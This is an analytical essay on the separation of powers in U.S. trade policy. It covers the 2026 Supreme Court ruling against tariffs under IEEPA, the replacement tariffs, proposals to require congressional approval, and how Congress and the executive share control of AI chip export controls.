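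Two groups of small businesses sued, one of them alongside twelve states. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs at all. (It dismissed the *Learning Resources* suit itself, because the plaintiffs had filed in the wrong court, and decided the issue in the companion case, *V.O.S. Selections*.)

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that IEEPA authorizes the president to "regulate" importation and lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", but never mentions duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, regulates the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the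 law unconstitutional. And in the statute's almost fifty years, no president had previously used it to impose tariffs.

The majority also addressed the older cases. It described *Yoshida* as one limited opinion from a specialized court, which was not enough to show that "regulate" had a settled meaning when Congress reused the word in 1977. *Algonquin* concerned a statute that mentions duties and lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary", and *Dames & Moore* did not involve tariffs.

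Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, drew the opposite conclusion from the history. Congress wrote IEEPA soon after courts had upheld Nixon's surcharge and Ford's oil fee under provisions that did not specifically authorize tariffs. If Congress had wanted to exclude tariffs, he argued, it would not have repeated the words that had just supported one. He also found it odd that, under the majority's reading, the president may use IEEPA to block all imports from China but not to charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

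The majority replied that tariffs differ in kind from the other powers in IEEPA because they raise revenue from Americans. That is a good answer about the taxing power, and the government conceded that the president has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime. But it is weaker on Meyer and Sitaraman's concern about who controls foreign commerce. A ban hurts an importer more than a duty does, and the ruling leaves the president's power to ban goods intact.

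The six justices also disagreed about how to reach the result. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language before concluding that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political significance. The government had told the Court that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and that deals based on them could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts saw those figures as a reason to doubt that Congress had delegated the power in vague words. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

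This split matters for Meyer and Sitaraman's argument against foreign affairs exceptionalism. The government and the dissenters wanted the Court to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. Roberts refused, at least for tariffs, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. He also left open whether the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

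In the same part of the opinion, Roberts overstated how strictly Congress has limited the tariff powers it delegates. He wrote that it had delegated them only "subject to strict limits", such as caps and time limits, but Section 232 has neither. In a footnote, he counted Section 232 as strictly limited anyway because the Commerce Department must investigate first. He did not mention how little that investigation restrains a president after *Transpacific* and *PrimeSource*.

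### What replaced the emergency tariffs

Kavanaugh predicted that the decision might not constrain presidents much, because other statutes could justify most of the same tariffs. In his view the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". The majority declined to speculate about that.

The president switched to Section 122 the same day. He used it to put a 10 percent duty on nearly all imports from February 24 to July 24, the full 150 days, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Small businesses and a group of states sued again, and in May the trade court ruled against him two to one. Section 122 requires "balance-of-payments deficits", and the majority held that the phrase refers to deficits as officials measured them in 1974. According to Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful*, the president had cited other things, including the trade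 deficit and the country's negative net investment position.

The dissenting judge objected mainly that the government no longer publishes those older measures, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). The objection is serious because a power that depends on discontinued statistics is nearly useless. But Congress wrote the section with the gold problem of 1971 in mind, and it can update the law if it wants the section to cover trade deficits.

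The victory in the U.S. Court of International Trade's *State of Oregon v. United States* protected only Washington State, a spice company and a toy company. The court dismissed the claims of Oregon and other states. In June the Federal Circuit let the government keep collecting the duty during the appeal and called the government's case "likely to succeed on the merits", AP (2026) reported. Around the end of August, after the tariffs had expired, the two companies were still defending their win in the Federal Circuit, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

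Congress could have extended them, but Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, thought that unlikely with midterm elections approaching and voters unhappy about prices. The president turned to Section 301 instead. On July 23, the day before the deadline, he announced new tariffs on 60 countries over forced labor (Datoc 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). Most major trading partners still faced a baseline of 10 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026).

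So Kavanaugh was largely right about the practical effect, though the ruling cost the government money. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to Wiseman, and the government had to start paying refunds. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that in November the government was still contesting an order to refund every importer who had paid the illegal tariffs.

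The change of statute also gave importers official findings to challenge, because Section 301 requires the US Trade Representative to investigate and publish its findings, which IEEPA never did. In the trade court in September, small businesses argued that the Trade Representative's report does not justify the forced labor tariffs, according to Law360's *Trump's Rationale On Forced Labor Tariffs Misses, CIT Told*. The 2026 ruling will have constrained presidents more than Kavanaugh expected if judges examine that report closely, but it will mostly have added procedural requirements if they defer to the report as they did to the Commerce Department's findings on steel.

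IEEPA still affects what importers pay. Law360 reports in *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* that the trade court upheld the president's use of the statute to end the duty-free exemption for low-value packages. Under this ruling, the president may use IEEPA to remove an exemption from duties that other laws impose, even though he may not use it to create a duty.

### Making Congress vote first

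Since courts mostly decide which statute a president may use, firmer limits would have to come from Congress. The main proposal Meyer and Sitaraman discuss is S. 3013, a 2018 bill by Senator Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. The bill would require the president to send Congress any proposal to restrict imports under Section 232, and fast-track rules would guarantee a yes-or-no vote. The restriction would take effect only if both houses approved.

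If every member votes, Congress now needs 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators to stop a tariff over a veto, so the president can keep it with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under Corker's bill, a majority of either chamber, 218 representatives or 51 senators, could stop it.

In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs. That was far too few votes to override a veto, and House leaders had blocked votes on such resolutions. If the tariffs had needed Congress's approval in advance, the same 51 senators could have stopped them without the House.

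Under Corker's bill, the president's proposed tariff would have no legal force until Congress passed a law approving it and he signed it, which is how the Constitution says laws are made. One house could block the tariff by refusing to pass the law. This differs from the unconstitutional legislative veto, which canceled decisions that already had legal force.

Kavanaugh would say that Congress already has more power than this arithmetic suggests. In his *Learning Resources* dissent, he pointed out that the executive branch needs money every year to carry out tariffs, and that either house can refuse to approve it. He is right, but as he acknowledged, Congress usually bundles spending into large bills, so a house that wanted to stop one tariff might have to risk a government shutdown.

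*Trade and the Separation of Powers* argues that the fast-track vote in Corker's bill would let Congress respond quickly in a real security crisis, which makes delay a less serious objection than it might seem. The events of 2026 suggest that the bill's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. It covered only Section 232, so a president who lost a vote on steel could immediately try Section 301.

The veto is the hardest problem for reform. A president who values these powers will veto a bill that limits them, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, the same majorities the bill was meant to make unnecessary. In July 2018 the Senate voted 88 to 11 for a nonbinding motion that Congress should have a role in Section 232 tariffs, but Corker's bill died without a vote. Senators seem more willing to support the principle than to fight their own party's president over it. Reform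 would have a better chance under a president who didn't want the power, or as part of a bill the president badly needed.

The Trade Review Act of 2025, from Senators Maria Cantwell and Chuck Grassley, would apply more widely. The president would have to notify Congress of a new or higher tariff within 48 hours, and the tariff would end after 60 days unless Congress approved it. The White House said in April 2025 that the president would veto the bill. It had not become law by July 2026, when he imposed the new Section 301 tariffs. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

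### Expiry dates, trade deals and a different court

Claussen and Meyer propose three changes of their own. They would have the president's trade restrictions expire after 90 or 180 days, require Congress to approve trade agreements before they take effect, and send appeals in trade cases to the D.C. Circuit. All three would need legislation, so they face the same veto.

An expiry date has a political advantage over Corker's bill because it lets members of Congress end a tariff by doing nothing. If Destler is right about why they gave up setting tariffs, they may not want to vote on each new one. House leaders can now preserve the president's tariffs by keeping a resolution off the floor, but under an expiry rule, blocking a vote would let the tariffs lapse.

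Section 122's 150-day limit has already been tested. Congress did not extend the duty, so it lapsed on time, but by then the president had replaced it with tariffs that have no comparable time limit. An expiry rule would therefore have to cover every tariff statute and stop a president from reimposing the same tariff under another name.

Short deadlines also make tariffs less useful. A company is unlikely to build a steel mill because of a tariff that may last 90 days, and a foreign government can wait for it to expire. Supporters of the reform can reply that Congress should vote on tariffs meant to last for years.

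The proposal to require congressional approval of trade agreements addresses a newer practice. The administration used the emergency tariffs to obtain deals with China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others, and Kavanaugh warned that striking down the tariffs could make those deals uncertain. If Congress had approved them by statute, they would have depended less on the president's reading of IEEPA. But a president could avoid the requirement by not signing an agreement. He could lower a tariff he had imposed while the other government announced a concession, and both could deny that they had a deal. The requirement would work much better if Congress also limited the president's power to impose tariffs.

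The argument for moving appeals to the D.C. Circuit is that its judges routinely examine whether agencies have justified their decisions, while the Federal Circuit deferred to the president in all three steel cases. That argument looked stronger before 2025. Since then, the trade court has ruled against both the IEEPA and Section 122 tariffs, and the Federal Circuit, with four judges dissenting, rejected the IEEPA tariffs before the Supreme Court did. Specialized trade judges are evidently willing to rule against a president when they think the statute supports doing so. On Section 232, the D.C. Circuit would have to follow *Algonquin*, as the Federal Circuit does. In that case, the Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's own narrower reading of the law.

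## Whether the argument reaches export controls on chips and AI

"Trade and the Separation of Powers" (2019) does not discuss export controls, but they regulate foreign commerce just as tariffs do, so the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose them too. Since then, they have become a central part of American policy toward China, because the most advanced AI systems run largely on chips that American companies design. The executive branch decides which foreign buyers may have those chips.

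### The law behind the chip controls

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. It directs the president to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that have military uses. He can control an item even after it leaves the country, so a company in Singapore may need American permission to resell an Nvidia chip to a buyer in China.

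The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, carries out most of the export control work. It keeps a list of controlled items and another of restricted foreign buyers, and it reviews license applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under ECRA, officials are to use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", but the statute doesn't name any chips or set performance limits. BIS chose those limits itself when it restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, and it has changed them several times since.

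ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all the public comment and court review that other agencies face. The executive must notify two congressional committees before it amends the regulations, but the committees can't block the changes. An exporter can still argue in court that a rule is unconstitutional or wholly outside the statute, but it generally can't argue that BIS ignored the evidence, which is how companies usually challenge regulations. So the comparison with drug approval works no better here than it did for tariffs, even though BIS is an agency and the president is not.

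BIS can also change policy without issuing a rule. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. On May 13, two days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that settled one such question by confirming that sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still needed a license.

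ECRA has no expiry date. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, did, and its lapse is a discouraging example for anyone who wants to control presidents with sunset clauses. The act expired in August 2001 because Congress could not agree on a replacement. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency under IEEPA, citing the lapse, and ordered the export regulations to continue. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed ECRA seventeen years later. Congress probably never wanted the controls to end, but even if it had, letting the statute expire would not have ended them.

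The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs would not prevent a repeat, because it did not affect the power to prohibit exports. The chip controls rest on ECRA in any case. The ruling does bar charging exporters under IEEPA, but the Constitution's ban on export taxes already made such charges doubtful.

A nondelegation challenge to ECRA would also face an unfavorable precedent in *Curtiss-Wright*, the 1936 export control case behind much of foreign affairs exceptionalism. Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other, and the Court said Congress could delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home. Judges therefore have more reason to accept a broad delegation for export controls than for any other part of trade law.

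### The president's claim to power of his own

Claussen and Meyer do discuss export controls briefly, without analyzing ECRA. They list the 2022 chip rules among the measures that both the Trump and Biden administrations justified as "economic security", along with the steel tariffs, the attempted ban on TikTok and new limits on investment. They worry mainly about what government lawyers argue when someone challenges such measures. In the first steel case, the Justice Department argued that Section 232 merely added Congress's authority to "the President's independent powers". In the case about Turkish steel, it called foreign policy and national security "quintessentially executive".

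Presidents of both parties have taken this view. In 2023 Congress approved a trade agreement with Taiwan and required the administration to show it drafts of any later one. President Biden signed the law but said he would disregard such requirements where they infringed his constitutional power to negotiate.

Claussen and Meyer reply that the Constitution gives Congress power over taxes and foreign commerce and never mentions "national security". Meyer represented the importers in the first steel case, as the article discloses, so he is not a neutral reader of the government's briefs, but the quotations are still hard to explain away.

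Their reply is stronger for steel than for chips. A steel tariff taxes purchases inside the United States, often for openly economic reasons. A rule meant to keep computing power from a rival's military is much closer to the president's role as commander in chief. Even for chips, though, the founding-era precedent they cite favors Congress. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a merchant ship during an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had cut off trade with France and authorized the navy to stop ships sailing to French ports, but the captain had followed executive orders to stop ships sailing from French ports as well. If Congress bans a chip sale outright, this case suggests that the president can't license it by citing his own powers.

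### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), and it took effect on publication four days later. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

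The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which comes to 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

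The new rule controls rented computing time indirectly, by regulating chips according to how the data center will use them. It does so because ECRA covers the export and transfer of items, and BIS had long treated rented computing time as a service rather than an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS control remote access directly. A data center operator could cite that vote as evidence that BIS didn't already have the power, but the argument would be hard to win because ECRA explicitly lets officials restrict exports by end use.

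ECRA's exemptions allowed the rule to take effect two months before the public comment period ends on January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster writes that industry had not generally expected some of the changes, which will affect many kinds of business, and that the rule makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier data center arrangements were legal. Ordinary rulemaking would have let companies raise these points before the rule took effect.

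According to BIS's announcement, though, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, a White House body, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. That is probably lawful, because ECRA gives the underlying authority to the president. But it weakens the usual argument for delegation, which is that specialists make better technical decisions than politicians.

### The government's share of chip sales

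In August 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for export licenses. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. In December, Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200 chip, at 25 percent.

Two official documents put the H200 policy into effect in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for export licenses on H200-class chips with case-by-case review. It requires exporters to certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. A presidential proclamation under Section 232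 put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of imported chips that includes the H200, but exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses.

The import tariff applies to Nvidia's chips bound for China because they are made in Taiwan and must first enter the United States for testing. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the government collects $7,500. This is legally an import duty, though its economic effect is close to that of the revenue share the president announced.

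The form matters because a direct payment would have faced two serious objections. ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application, and the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The government may charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the port services the exporter used. A 15 percent share of revenue has even less to do with the cost of processing a license.

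An import tariff formally avoids both objections, which is presumably why the administration chose it. But the export tax objection partly remains. If chips that stay in the country are mostly exempt, the duty falls mainly on chips that leave, and a court could decide that it taxes them because they are exports. The government can answer that foreign-made chips are imports when they arrive, whatever happens to them afterward. Section 232 also fits this tariff poorly, because a chip that stops briefly for testing displaces no American product. Courts might well accept the use of Section 232 anyway, given how they have treated the steel tariffs.

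Nvidia is the obvious company to challenge the charge in court, but it needs the government's permission for future sales. An unlawful charge can last a long time if the only companies paying it would rather pay than lose their licenses.

The arrangement also makes the security reasoning harder to follow. If H200s would strengthen China's military, a payment to the Treasury doesn't change that, and if they wouldn't, it is unclear why the sale needs a license. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese competitors such as Huawei. That is a reasonable argument for selling the chips, but not for requiring the 25 percent payment.

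### Applying the article's tests to chips

Meyer and Sitaraman ask whether the reasons for presidential control hold in trade. They do not ask this about chip exports, where some of those reasons hold better than they do for tariffs.

Intelligence is the clearest example. To stop a banned buyer from using a shell company in Malaysia, officials need to know who owns the company and where its last shipment went. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't investigate thousands of buyers. Secrecy has a better justification here than in trade talks, because without it a smuggler could learn which of his companies the government has identified.

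Speed also matters more for export controls than for tariffs. If Congress debates a ban for six months, Chinese companies can stockpile chips in the meantime, and the United States can't easily get them back. A tariff that starts late can still work on every later shipment. But speed is essential only for the first step, so Congress could let BIS freeze sales at once and then vote on whether to continue the freeze, much as Claussen and Meyer propose for tariffs. Stockpiling is also less of a problem with remote access, because the chips are in other countries and the November rule covers later changes in how a data center uses them.

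The domestic effects of chip controls favor congressional authority over them. The controls affect how much revenue American companies have for research, how many chips American buyers can get, and where companies build data centers. The January rule was partly meant to protect domestic supply, since it made exporters certify that sales to China would not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. Dividing scarce chips between domestic buyers and exporters is ordinary economic policy.

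Presidents also bargain with chip controls, as they do with tariffs. In November 2025, as part of the administration's trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there license-free access to advanced chips, "consistent with" a framework that the two governments had announced in 2025 and that Congress never voted on.

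Even Claussen and Meyer's proposal to require congressional approval of trade agreements might not affect the Emirates rule. The proposal covers only binding agreements, and BIS can change a country's status under ECRA without an agreement. To give Congress a say in such a deal, the reform would have to limit BIS's authority under ECRA.

Lobbying is another reason for caution about presidential control. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and AMD pressed the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Senator Warren asked the president to confirm that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would not be at the negotiating table with China. Huang left in November amid a scandal. Bragg (2026), in *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal*, lists President Trump and Commerce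 Secretary Howard Lutnick among its key players, though being listed is not evidence of wrongdoing. Still, few companies can discuss their export licenses with the president in person, and a smaller firm that wants the opposite policy has no comparable access.

Congress is also susceptible to lobbying. In December 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it, congressional leaders dropped a provision from the defense bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. But in Congress, the provision's supporters could try again the next year with other members, and they got chip limits into the next bill.

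### A Congress that wants stricter limits

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggled chips easier to trace, and the MATCH Act aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

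The AI Overwatch Act bears most directly on the separation of powers. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in the House in December 2025 would have given Congress 30 days to review a license for advanced chips and block it by joint resolution, roughly as Congress can do with arms sales. This check is weak because the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

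The measure now headed for the defense bill is firmer. It would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The less powerful H200 would stay under case-by-case review. The president could not waive such a ban unless the statute let him, so Congress would be making the decision itself, as it once did with tariff rates.

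Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. Faisal describes Scott's endorsement as the last approval the measures needed to join the package. They were not yet law on December 7, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, who leads the effort in the Senate, was still urging his colleagues to pass them.

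The defense bill helps with the veto problem that stopped tariff reform. Congress passes the bill every year, and a president who vetoes it also rejects military spending policy and pay provisions that he and most members want. President Trump vetoed it anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Claussen and Meyer expected reform to pass in roughly this way, inside a larger bill, and suggested that economic security could persuade members to support it.

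Meyer and Sitaraman were thinking of limits on the president's power to restrict trade, but here Congress wants more restriction than he does. This doesn't undermine their constitutional argument, since they say the separation of powers shouldn't favor any particular policy. It is more of a problem for their two paradigms, because each branch is making the argument that Meyer and Sitaraman assign to the other. The president has been treating chips partly as a source of revenue and exports, while members of Congress talk about China's military.

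It also complicates their claim that Congress is valuable because it represents local economic interests. Few districts gain directly from a ban on selling chips to China, and those with chip companies may lose. Members seem to be responding to broad national opinion instead. In a survey reported by IANS, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. Banks cited "over 60 per cent", which matches the result for a more general question about priorities in chip trade. This fits Nzelibe's account of Congress, in which a majority has to satisfy many different places, better than an account in which local producers run the legislature.

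The tariff reforms would not transfer well to a dispute like this one. Under a rule like Senator Corker's, which required Congress to approve new trade restrictions, one chamber could have blocked the November rule on remote access. A 90-day expiry date would let chip controls lapse whenever Congress was deadlocked. Members who worry about weak controls instead need a requirement that Congress approve any loosening, such as the January rule on the H200. But voting on individual licenses would be slow, and fixed limits in a statute go out of date quickly. An 18-month ban passed in December 2026 would run until mid-2028. Blackwell may be an old chip by then, and Congress would have to decide again where to set the limit.
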